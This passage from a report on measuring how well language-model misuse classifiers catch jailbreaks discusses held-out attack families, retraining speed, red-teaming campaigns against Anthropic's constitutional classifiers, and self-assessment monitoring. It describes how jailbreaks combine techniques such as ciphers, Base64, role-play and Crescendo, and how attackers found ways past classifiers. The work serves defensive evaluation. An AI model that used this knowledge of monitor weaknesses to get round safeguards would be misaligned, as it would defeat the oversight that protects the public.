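| Worst family (cipher) | 100 | 50 | 22% | 15–30% | 0.12% | 0.91 |
| Random split, no family held out | 400 | 150 | 98% | 97–99% | 0.11% | over 0.99 |

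## Whether held-out families give a fair estimate

The invented classifier in the results table above catches 98% of familiar attacks, 59% of attacks from an average held-out family and 22% of attacks from the worst one. Which figure is a fair estimate depends on whether the operator wants to know what share of today's attacks the classifier catches, how well it will do against the next new family, or how often a determined person can get past it.

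### Three quantities to estimate

Suppose a classifier catches 99% of attacks from known families and 40% of attacks from new ones. If a share w of all attacks comes from new families, the overall detection rate is

(1 − w) × 99% + w × 40%.

For the same classifier, this gives 96% if new families make up 5% of attacks and 70% if they make up half. A held-out family test gives the 40%, and a random split gives something close to the 99%. Neither gives w, the share of attacks that come from new families, which the operator has to estimate from traffic and which can change quickly.

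For the next new family, the relevant figure is the 40%, although a single family can be far from the average.

Even a high detection rate on each family may not stop an attacker who can try several. Suppose an attacker tries six families, and the classifier catches each of them 90% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, the classifier catches all six attempts with probability 0.9^6, or 53%, so the attacker gets through at least once about 47% of the time. Independence is a strong assumption. If the classifier reacts mainly to the underlying request, it may miss the same requests in every family, and the attacker's chance of getting through stays near 10%. If it misses different requests in each family, that chance could be as high as 60%.

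The detection rates in the results table are much lower than 90%. If outcomes are independent, an attacker who tried all six of those families would get through at least once almost 98% of the time. An attacker who already knew that ciphers worked best would get through on the first attempt 78% of the time. The 98% figure assumes that the attacker can keep trying. If the operator suspends accounts after a flag, each flagged attempt loses the attacker an account. The model may also refuse a prompt that gets past the classifier.

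A held-out family test directly estimates only the second quantity, how well the classifier will detect the next new attack family, and that estimate can be too high or too low.

### Why the estimate may be too low

The classifier learns nothing about the held-out family in the test, but in practice developers collect examples of a new attack once they notice it, then retrain. A few examples can be enough, as when Akhi added 24 encoded and split requests to the training data. Adding 48 or 120 did no better, and even the 24 caused false alarms on harmless encoded prompts.

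*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of quick repair with six attack strategies. The researchers gave each defence as few as one successful example of each strategy and had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of it, aimed at other harmful requests. The best defence, a classifier fine-tuned on the imitations, cut the success rate of further attacks of the same form by 99.6% on average, and of altered forms by 93.6%. Without the imitations, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% with the full 1,000.

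Some attack families are harder to learn from examples than others. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to compare each prompt with a library of known jailbreaks and a second agent to check the model's answer. When the second agent catches an attack that the first one missed, the system adds the prompt to the library. The library started empty, and the first agent's detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts. The agent soon caught nearly all attacks built on fixed templates but did much worse on PAIR and TAP, which vary their wording.

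A system like this can learn only from attacks that it eventually catches. In a separate test with a full library, Chang and colleagues used only jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. The first agent missed 13.7% of them, and the second caught 15.9% of those misses. The remaining misses would never have been added to the library.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the retraining of a commercial misuse classifier from the Chinese security company Sangfor. Between April and June 2026, an automated process took 16 to 24 hours to add each new threat to the classifier, where staff had previously needed 40 to 90 hours. It dealt with 14 of 15 threats. The exception was an attack in a language that the models generating the training data handled poorly. The 16 to 24 hours don't include the time before anyone noticed the threat.

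That earlier delay can matter far more than the speed of retraining. Suppose a new family is in steady use for 90 days, the classifier catches 40% of its attacks before retraining and 97% afterwards, and retraining takes two days. Over the whole period, the classifier catches 89% of the family's attacks if developers notice it after 10 days, but 67% if they notice it after 45. Retraining in one day instead of two would add less than one percentage point in either case.

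The held-out score therefore underestimates the classifier's performance over the life of an attack family, but it may be about right for the period before retraining. For some harms, only that period matters. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may not be enough on its own when a single harmful answer can directly cause substantial damage.

#### New attacks made from old parts

The estimate may also be too low because many new attacks combine known techniques, whereas the test keeps one technique out of training completely. According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a jailbreak usually combines several distinct techniques. An attacker might encode the request, give the model a persona and add invented earlier turns in which the model complied. The student attacks on the Italian model Minerva used an average of 1.7 technique families per conversation.

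A classifier that has learned the parts of an attack may recognise a new combination of them. Some of the altered attacks in *Rapid Response* were such combinations. For example, some used Crescendo, which leads a conversation gradually towards a forbidden topic, with the user's messages encoded in Base64 or in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. The 93.6% reduction is therefore partly evidence that classifiers can handle recombined attacks, but it also covers simpler changes, such as a switch from one cipher to another. The classifier had also already learned from an example of the main strategy.

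Similarly, Zaro's network traffic detectors were generally better at catching blends of known families than attacks from held-out ones. But averaging the features of two network attacks is only loosely comparable to combining two jailbreak techniques. Combining techniques in text can also hide one of them. For example, encoding a whole role-play prompt in Base64 leaves none of the usual role-play wording visible.

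None of this shows how often a new jailbreak uses a new technique. *AI Security Leaderboard* built its taxonomy largely from public techniques, so the taxonomy can't show how many attacks fall outside it. An operator could measure this by labelling the techniques in each new attack and counting the attacks that use only earlier techniques. If nearly all do, the operator should give more weight to tests on new combinations than to tests that remove a technique entirely.

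#### One family fewer in training

If there are six families, the deployed classifier trains on all six, but each test classifier trains on only five. The test classifier might have learned something useful about attacks in general from the missing family.

The variety of training data seems to matter more than the amount, but the evidence is mixed. When Akhi cut the training set to a quarter of its size, accuracy on the held-out test hardly changed, going from 75.5% to 76.2%. ProtectAI-v2, a detector built on the same language model but trained on other data, was 93.6% accurate on the same test. It caught all 300 encoded attacks, while Akhi's classifier caught 18.2%. Akhi thinks ProtectAI's training data covered more types of attack, but if these included encoded requests, the comparison doesn't show that variety helps with unseen families.

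Fomin found that more related training data can make detection worse. Holding out whole categories instead of single datasets lowered overall accuracy by 2.6 points, but detection of attacks hidden in emails rose by 9.9 points when the two other datasets of indirect prompt injections were also held out.

An evaluator can estimate the effect by holding out one family, training on three, four and then five of the others, and averaging the detection rates over different choices of families. If the detection rate rises from 50% to 54% and then 56%, a sixth training family would probably add a point or two. If the rate is still rising steeply at five families, the held-out score is probably well below what the deployed classifier would achieve.

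### Why the estimate may be too high

An evaluator can hold out only attacks that somebody has noticed and recorded. All twelve jailbreak families that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, for example, came from work that was already public. People with a private method that works have good reason not to publish it, so the families missing from the test probably include some that current classifiers are bad at detecting.

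Developers also know the published attacks. A developer who has read about cipher jailbreaks may add a step that decodes suspicious text. If the evaluator then holds out ciphers, the classifier does well partly because of that step. The result is fair for ciphers but a poor guide to how the classifier will handle a new kind of attack that nobody has prepared for. Keeping some families sealed until the final test prevents developers from tuning the classifier on those records, but they may still have read about the same attacks in the literature.

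#### What the language model has already read

Most misuse classifiers are built on a language model, which may have been trained on descriptions of an attack before anyone trained the classifier. Papers, forum posts and code repositories describe jailbreaks in detail, often with the full prompts. The model's developer may also have trained it to refuse known jailbreaks, which could affect the activations that a probe uses. Holding a family out of the classifier's training data does not undo this earlier training.

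An evaluator can look for the effect by building the same classifier on two language models with different training cutoffs (the dates their training data ends). The detection rates below are invented, and each family is held out in the usual way.

| Language model | Families published before both cutoffs | Families published between the cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 70% | 40% |
| Newer | 75% | 60% |

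The newer model does 5 points better on the older families, which could have been described in both models' training data. It does 20 points better on the later families, which could have been described only in the newer model's training data. The extra 15 points may therefore come from that exposure, but this is a rough estimate because the later families also left more room for improvement.

Publication dates are an imperfect guide to whether a model has seen test material. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes, in discussing coding benchmarks, that a model's developer may have private access to material before it becomes public. Later models can also train on a test set once it is released, so a test set that one model has not seen may be in its successor's training data.

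#### Families from the same source

Held-out families may share more with the training data than a real new attack would. Akhi generated all the attacks in one synthetic dataset. The classifier caught about 45% of those whose types were missing from training, but only 22.2% of 60 human-written injections from a public dataset. The public injections may be harder for other reasons, and 60 is a small sample. Still, the held-out result would have been a poor predictor of how the classifier did on other people's attacks.

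Fomin gives a similar warning about holding out datasets. If the datasets were made by similar methods, the test understates the fall in performance that an operator would see. If they are unlike the operator's traffic, the test could understate or overstate that fall.

A held-out test also has no attackers who change their attacks in response to the classifier. Nasr and colleagues, whom Fomin cites, got past twelve recently published defences with such adaptive attacks.

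### Whether the next family resembles the known ones

These arguments conflict. Whether held-out families give a fair estimate for the next new family depends mainly on whether that family will be like a random draw from the same pool as the known ones. If it is, each family was equally likely to appear last, so holding out a known family closely imitates meeting a new one. The average held-out detection rate is then a fair estimate of the detection rate on the new family for a classifier trained on one fewer family than the deployed one.

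Held-out families give a fair estimate only if new families are about as hard to detect as the known ones. New families will be harder to detect if attackers turn to whatever the current classifier misses, and easier if most of them are close copies of recent families.

If the assumption holds, the order in which the families appeared shouldn't matter. An evaluator who knows the dates can test this:

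1. Put the families in order of first known use.
2. Train on the first four and test on the fifth, then train on the first five and test on the sixth, and so on. Use the same harmless records and the same false-positive rate throughout, so that only the attacks change.
3. Average the detection rates.
4. Repeat with the families in shuffled orders, and see where the result for the real order falls among the others.

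Eight families can be ordered in 40,320 ways, but the evaluator needs only 162 different classifiers to cover them all, because the evaluator can test each classifier on every family missing from its training data.

Suppose the average detection rate is 45% in the real order and 58% across all shuffled orders, and only 3% of the shuffled orders give a rate of 45% or lower. Then new families have been harder to detect than randomly drawn ones would be, and the ordinary held-out score is probably too high. A real-order rate well above the shuffled ones would suggest that new families have been easier to detect and the score is too low. A rate near the middle is weak evidence that new families resemble random draws, because with only eight families the test can miss even a large difference.

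Putting families in date order also keeps later attacks out of the training data. PAIR appeared before TAP, so a developer could have trained on PAIR before meeting TAP, but not the other way round. An ordinary held-out test that treats them as separate families trains on each and tests on the other. It makes sense to keep related families separate in a dated test, since real new attacks are often related to earlier ones.

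A test on newer attacks has to use attacks that actually appeared after the classifier's training data. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) inserts actual jailbreaks into a stream of prompts from step 500 onwards. This tests whether a monitor detects a change in the traffic, but the paper acknowledges that it doesn't show the jailbreaks were newer than the classifier's training data.

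### What happened when researchers ordered attacks by date

Malware researchers faced this problem earlier. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that two common faults had inflated the published F1 scores of Android malware detectors, which were as high as 0.99. Many studies used a mix of apps unlike what a detector would encounter in use, and many ignored time when splitting the data, so a detector could train on apps newer than the ones in its test, which is impossible in real use. The researchers set rules for avoiding both faults and applied them to three published classifiers, using 129,000 apps spanning more than three years. The extended *TESSERACT* (2024) adds that even regularly retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

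#### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tests jailbreak detection on 3,900 attacks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from real chatbot users. Most of the attacks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared and voted on jailbreak templates. The researchers took 76 templates from archived copies of the site and drew ten attacks for each day, favouring templates that were popular or quickly gaining votes. They added a different harmful request to almost every attack.

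Researchers trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Its share of missed attacks rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They also tried retraining it every week, either with correct labels or with the labels the detector itself had assigned to the previous week's prompts.

| Detector | Attacks caught at 1% false positives | Attacks caught at 0.1% false positives |
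|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly with correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The attacks changed slowly, so the detector labelled nearly all of each week's prompts correctly, and the researchers could retrain it on its own labels. This worked less well when they started with only one week of labelled data. In that case, the retrained detector caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly fewer than one that was never retrained.

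The results were very different for AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attack tools that were not in the dataset. The self-taught detector caught 9% of AutoDAN's prompts and 12% of GCG's. A second method, which checks whether a suspicious prompt makes a model answer other harmful requests, caught 40% and 59% respectively. The unfamiliar wording affected this method less because it tests what a prompt does rather than how it is worded.

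These results are consistent because they measure different things. The monthly figures estimate detection of current traffic, most of which repeats a few popular templates. The figures for the two tools estimate detection of a new family. The overall miss rate can rise only slightly even when a detector misses almost every attack from a new family. If a detector catches 99.8% of familiar attacks and 10% of attacks from a family as hard as these, the overall miss rate reaches 5.5% when that family makes up only 6% of all attacks.

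The slow decline may also be too optimistic. Piet and colleagues built the detector on Llama-3.2-3B, which Meta released in 2024, after the last attack in the dataset. The model's training data may have included descriptions of the later templates, which would not have been available for a detector built in March 2023. But descriptions of AutoDAN and GCG were also public by the end of 2023, and the detector still missed most of their attacks, so any such exposure did not help much with those.

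The study covers only reusable, single-message jailbreaks written by hand. It assumes that attackers know nothing about the detector and don't respond to it. The dates are approximate because the researchers counted each JailbreakChat template as new on the day its votes peaked. The attacks are also three years old now.

#### New threats to a product in use

More recently, Ming and colleagues selected six of the threats that got past Sangfor's classifier between April and June 2026 and retrained it after each one. Three were new jailbreak techniques and three were harmful topics that the training data hadn't covered. The table shows the F1 score on each threat for the original March version, the version in use when the threat appeared, and the retrained version.

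| New threat, in order | March version | Version in use | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| False claims about territory | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Physically dangerous misinformation | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Help with gambling | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Role-play | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.97 |

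The middle column is a dated test, because the version in use had trained only on the threats before it. The average F1 score in that column was 0.64, compared with 0.98 after retraining. Training on earlier threats helped only a little with later ones. Five rounds of retraining raised the score on requests in mathematical symbols from 0.58 to 0.69, and one round that included such requests raised it to 0.97. So in this case, leaving one family out of training would not have made the held-out score much too low.

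Retraining also helped against other versions of the same technique. For each of the three jailbreak techniques, the researchers tested the classifier on a published attack that they had not used in training. On LogicBreak, which also disguises requests in formal notation, the F1 score rose from 0.77 to 0.92 after the last round of retraining.

F1 reflects false alarms as well as missed attacks, so it can't be read as a detection rate. On role-play, the March version already caught 97% of attacks, but it also flagged 67% of the harmless prompts in that test, so its problem was false alarms. On gambling, it caught only 43% of attacks.

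The average of 0.64 is also probably lower than it would be for a typical new threat, because the researchers chose only threats that had caused the classifier trouble, leaving out any new technique it handled correctly from the start. *JailbreaksOverTime* has the opposite bias, since its monthly figures leave out automated tools such as AutoDAN and GCG. To avoid both problems, an operator would have to record every new family when it first appears, including those the classifier catches, and score each with the classifier version in use that day.

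## What red teaming and live traffic add

A held-out family test involves no live attackers and seldom any real users. Developers get evidence about attackers from red teaming, in which they ask people to try to break a system, and about users from running the classifier on live traffic. Anthropic has published both kinds of results for several versions of one system, along with tests on stored attacks.

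### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers, trained on synthetic data. A language model generated example prompts and answers from a written list of permitted and forbidden content (the "constitution"). The developers then had these examples translated into other languages and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks.

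The main automated test was also synthetic, with 10,000 jailbreak prompts that included many of the most effective attacks of the time and some designed to get past classifiers. Adding the classifiers cut the attacks' success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%, so they stopped about 95% of the attacks that the model would otherwise have answered (1 − 4.4/86). This is not quite a detection rate, because it excludes the 14% of attacks that the model refused by itself, and the test doesn't show how many of those the classifiers would have flagged.

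Anthropic's researchers called the test jailbreaks "held-out", which could mean that only the prompts were new or that whole techniques were missing from training. The training data imitated known jailbreaks, and the test included many of the best-known ones, so some techniques were probably in both. It is safer to treat the 4.4% as a result for new prompts in largely familiar styles than as a result for held-out attack families.

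The red teaming tested an earlier prototype of the version that scored 4.4%. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which in this contest meant a single strategy that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and a classifier that flags more of everything is harder to get past. The later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

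In a one-week public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that the attackers had the advantage of an automatic grader that told them whether each answer was detailed enough, and of classifiers that the company did not update during the week. Even so, the earlier result of zero successes in 3,000 hours did not guarantee the same result over the next few thousand.

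### The two-stage system of 2026

Cunningham and colleagues' successor system, Constitutional Classifiers++, works in two stages. A probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the whole exchange. The system then averages the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the system needed 3.5% as much computation as the researchers' own version of the 2025 design.

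They also red-teamed that older design, two intermediate systems and the final one. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions at least half as well as an unguarded model.

| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
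| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of red teaming, participants found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system and no universal jailbreak. The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but a rate based on one event is very uncertain. If it and the 2025 design were equally easy to break, the final system would still have one or none of their combined 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time by chance. The conditions also changed between campaigns. The systems guarded different Claude models, and for the last two the researchers replaced half the questions, changed the rewards and gave participants more information about grading.

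The result also depends on who attacks the system. Nobody in the paid public programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system that had no probe, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues tested classifiers on about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used in classifier training. This held out the attackers but not their techniques. Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against the best probe. When they combined pairs of classifiers, they chose the weights that gave the lowest success rate on this same test set. This leaked test data into the choice of weights, but the effect was probably small for pairs that included a probe, since equal weights did almost as well.

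Red teaming can also expose faults outside the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through no matter how good the classifier was. A held-out test that runs only the classifier would not find these bugs.

The 0.05% figure comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which a system scores real queries without acting on them. It is the share of queries that the system would have refused, whether harmful or not. Even if all of those refusals were wrong, the false-positive rate would be about 0.05%, so live traffic can put an upper limit on false alarms without anyone labelling the queries. It can't do the same for missed attacks, because a classifier that never flagged anything would have a refusal rate of zero while missing every attack.

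Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But in the paper's table, the researchers' own version of the 2025 design refused 0.073% of live traffic, which makes the drop only about 32%. Both intermediate systems also refused less than the final one.

### Self-assessment and agreement between classifiers

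In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a method that Anthropic uses to monitor Claude's conversations. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason. This adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) puts the increase at under 2% in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026).

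Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger model prompted to act as a classifier. At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations the stronger model flagged and 94% of those it marked as high priority. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they do not account for harm that both miss.

Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them. Self-assessment flags 78% of the 800, or 624. It might also flag anywhere from none to all of the other 200, which the comparison doesn't measure, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. The lower end is more likely if the two methods tend to miss the same kinds of conversations. They may well do so, because Phoenix reports that Claude learned to write its assessments from examples by a stronger model, Claude Mythos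 Preview. The measured false-positive rate is also unreliable, because the comparison counts a false alarm whenever self-assessment correctly flags a harmful conversation that the stronger classifier missed.

Anthropic also held out harmful topics by removing examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. Phoenix reports that detection of the missing topic hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80–90% or higher. The method evidently doesn't need training examples of every kind of harm. But the language model had almost certainly read about fraud already, so the test doesn't show how the method would handle a harm the model hadn't read about. The model's general ability seems to matter a great deal. Across four model sizes, the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest.

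Self-assessment did much worse when Anthropic tested it as a way to block attacks in real time. The attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, so it stopped about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. An attacker who sees a refusal can change the prompt and try again. Anthropic therefore runs the method in the background, where users can't tell that it has flagged them, and passes accounts with several serious flags in a day to its safety team. The 78% and the 54% come from using the same method on different people, and neither figure could have been predicted from the other.

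### Looking for what every classifier missed

Human reviewers can start with the conversations on which two classifiers disagree, since at least one must be wrong about each. Finding what both missed is much harder. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations, 100 of them harmful, if both classifiers miss the same 20, about one unflagged conversation in 500,000 is harmful. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to read about 1.5 million random unflagged conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful one.

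Reviewers are more likely to find harmful conversations the classifier missed if they read more of those that scored just below the threshold. To estimate the total number of misses, they then have to weight each one they find by the inverse of its chance of selection. A harmful conversation with a very low score will still probably go unread.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review in which staff read only transcripts that a model had flagged. Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people sent while the filters were off, which flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is reasonable evidence about the flagged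 transcripts, but the review could not find harmful conversations that Sonnet 5 had missed.

Accounts discovered independently of the classifier offer a better check. If a victim or the police report an account, investigators can look up whether the classifier had already flagged it. If it had flagged 40 of 50 such accounts, its detection rate for misuse reported this way would be about 80%, with a Wilson interval of 67–89%. The calculation is circular if the classifier's flags led investigators to the accounts, and it gives little information about misuse that nobody reports.

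One monitoring method can also expose gaps in another. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. In one investigation, according to Phoenix, it found that a single customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. Such discoveries prove that the other classifiers missed some misuse and help developers retrain them, but they don't establish any classifier's detection rate.

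The same is true of the cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. They could still make a useful dated test if the company scored each one with the classifier version in use before its investigators learned of the case.

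### System cards and outside tests

System cards, which developers publish with new models, usually describe a whole product. In its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic judges that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That judgement covers several layers of protection, so readers can't work out the classifier's detection rate from it.

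Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. A safeguard's old test results may not hold when the model changes. A probe, for example, has to be retrained or at least retested, because the new model's activations may differ. A text classifier may give the same scores as before, but each attack it misses can be more dangerous if the new model is more capable.

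The static jailbreak tests in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, cover the model's refusals, not a classifier. OpenAI's older card for GPT-5 describes a two-stage biology monitor. Cunningham and colleagues note that its first stage checks only whether the content is about biology. A new jailbreak technique would have to hide the topic to get past that check, so holding out topics would test the stage more directly than holding out techniques. For Google's Gemini, the classifier evidence comes from a research paper on probes by Kramár and colleagues.

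Anthropic also gave government testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute access to its classifiers. The testers found weaknesses that the company patched, and a universal jailbreak that led it to redesign part of the system. This work was useful because it uncovered faults that a success rate would not have revealed.

Outside testers can also compare companies. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models in July 2026 with combinations of 67 mostly public jailbreak components. It counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. It also estimated what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search.

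| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 chosen by experts | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Cost is a useful measure because, unlike a detection rate, it can be compared with what an attacker can afford. But finding no universal combination doesn't rule them out. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the more than 100 million possible combinations could still be universal. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, so a skilled attacker might succeed where its search failed. The results also cover each product as a whole, so they can't be used to tell whether the model or a classifier stopped an attack.

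Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models, using private test prompts to measure how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, the rates were 1.4% and 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's costs or Anthropic's vulnerability counts, because each tester defines success differently. Anthropic acknowledges in a proposal for rating jailbreaks that the field has no agreed scale of severity.

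Gray Swan also runs public red-teaming contests, and its figures show why the success rate per attempt is a poor guide to how individual attackers fare. In one dataset, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break a model, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone who made 100 would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, yet 74% of them never succeeded. Most people made only a few attempts, a minority were far more skilled than the rest, or, probably, both.

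### Matching evidence to claims

Each kind of evidence supports a different claim about a classifier.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | It catches this share of new attacks that closely resemble its training data | Performance on other sources and techniques |
| Held-out family | Its training method catches this share of a known family it has not seen | Whether the next family will be as easy or hard to detect |
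| Held-out dataset | It catches this share of attacks that other people collected | Whether techniques, wording or formatting caused any failure |
| Later attacks | The version in use caught this share of the recorded attacks that appeared after its training | Attacks that nobody noticed |
| Red teaming | People with this much skill, time and access found this many ways through | What stronger attackers could do, and how much ordinary misuse it catches |
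| Live traffic | It flags this share of real use, which limits the false-positive rate, and it found these cases | How much misuse it missed |

A developer can combine several rows only if they describe the same version of the classifier at the same threshold. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a deliberately broad biology classifier, then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to allow more harmless work. The narrower version lets more biology through, so Anthropic could not simply pair a red-team result for the broad version with the replacement's lower false-positive rate.
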